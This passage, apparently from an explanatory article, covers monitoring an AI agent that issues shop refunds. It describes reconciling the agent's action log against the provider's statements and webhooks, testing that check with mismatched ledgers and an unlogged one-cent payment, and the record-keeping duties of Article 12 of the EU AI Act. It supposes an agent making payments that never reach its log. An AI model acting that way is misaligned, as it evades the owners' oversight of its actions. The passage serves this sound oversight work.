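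The team should also confirm that the check can detect mismatches. Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from the wrong runs, and their rules flagged all 199. The shop can run its check on Tuesday's statement and a copy of the log that contains only Monday's entries. The check should flag nearly every refund. The shop can also pay one cent to a test account without writing a log entry and see whether the alarm goes off the next morning.

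A daily comparison lets the script keep paying refunds for up to a day before anyone notices. If the provider offers webhooks, the program can match each refund against the action log within minutes and use the daily statement to catch refunds whose notifications were lost. The program should wait briefly before reporting a missing entry, because entries reach the action log slightly late.

### What EU law requires

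Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't require the record to exist before the action. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Whether the duty covers a particular agent depends on how the agent is used. Zhao adds that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent, or who has to write them. The shop must therefore decide for itself whether to write intent records first and compare them with the provider's statement.
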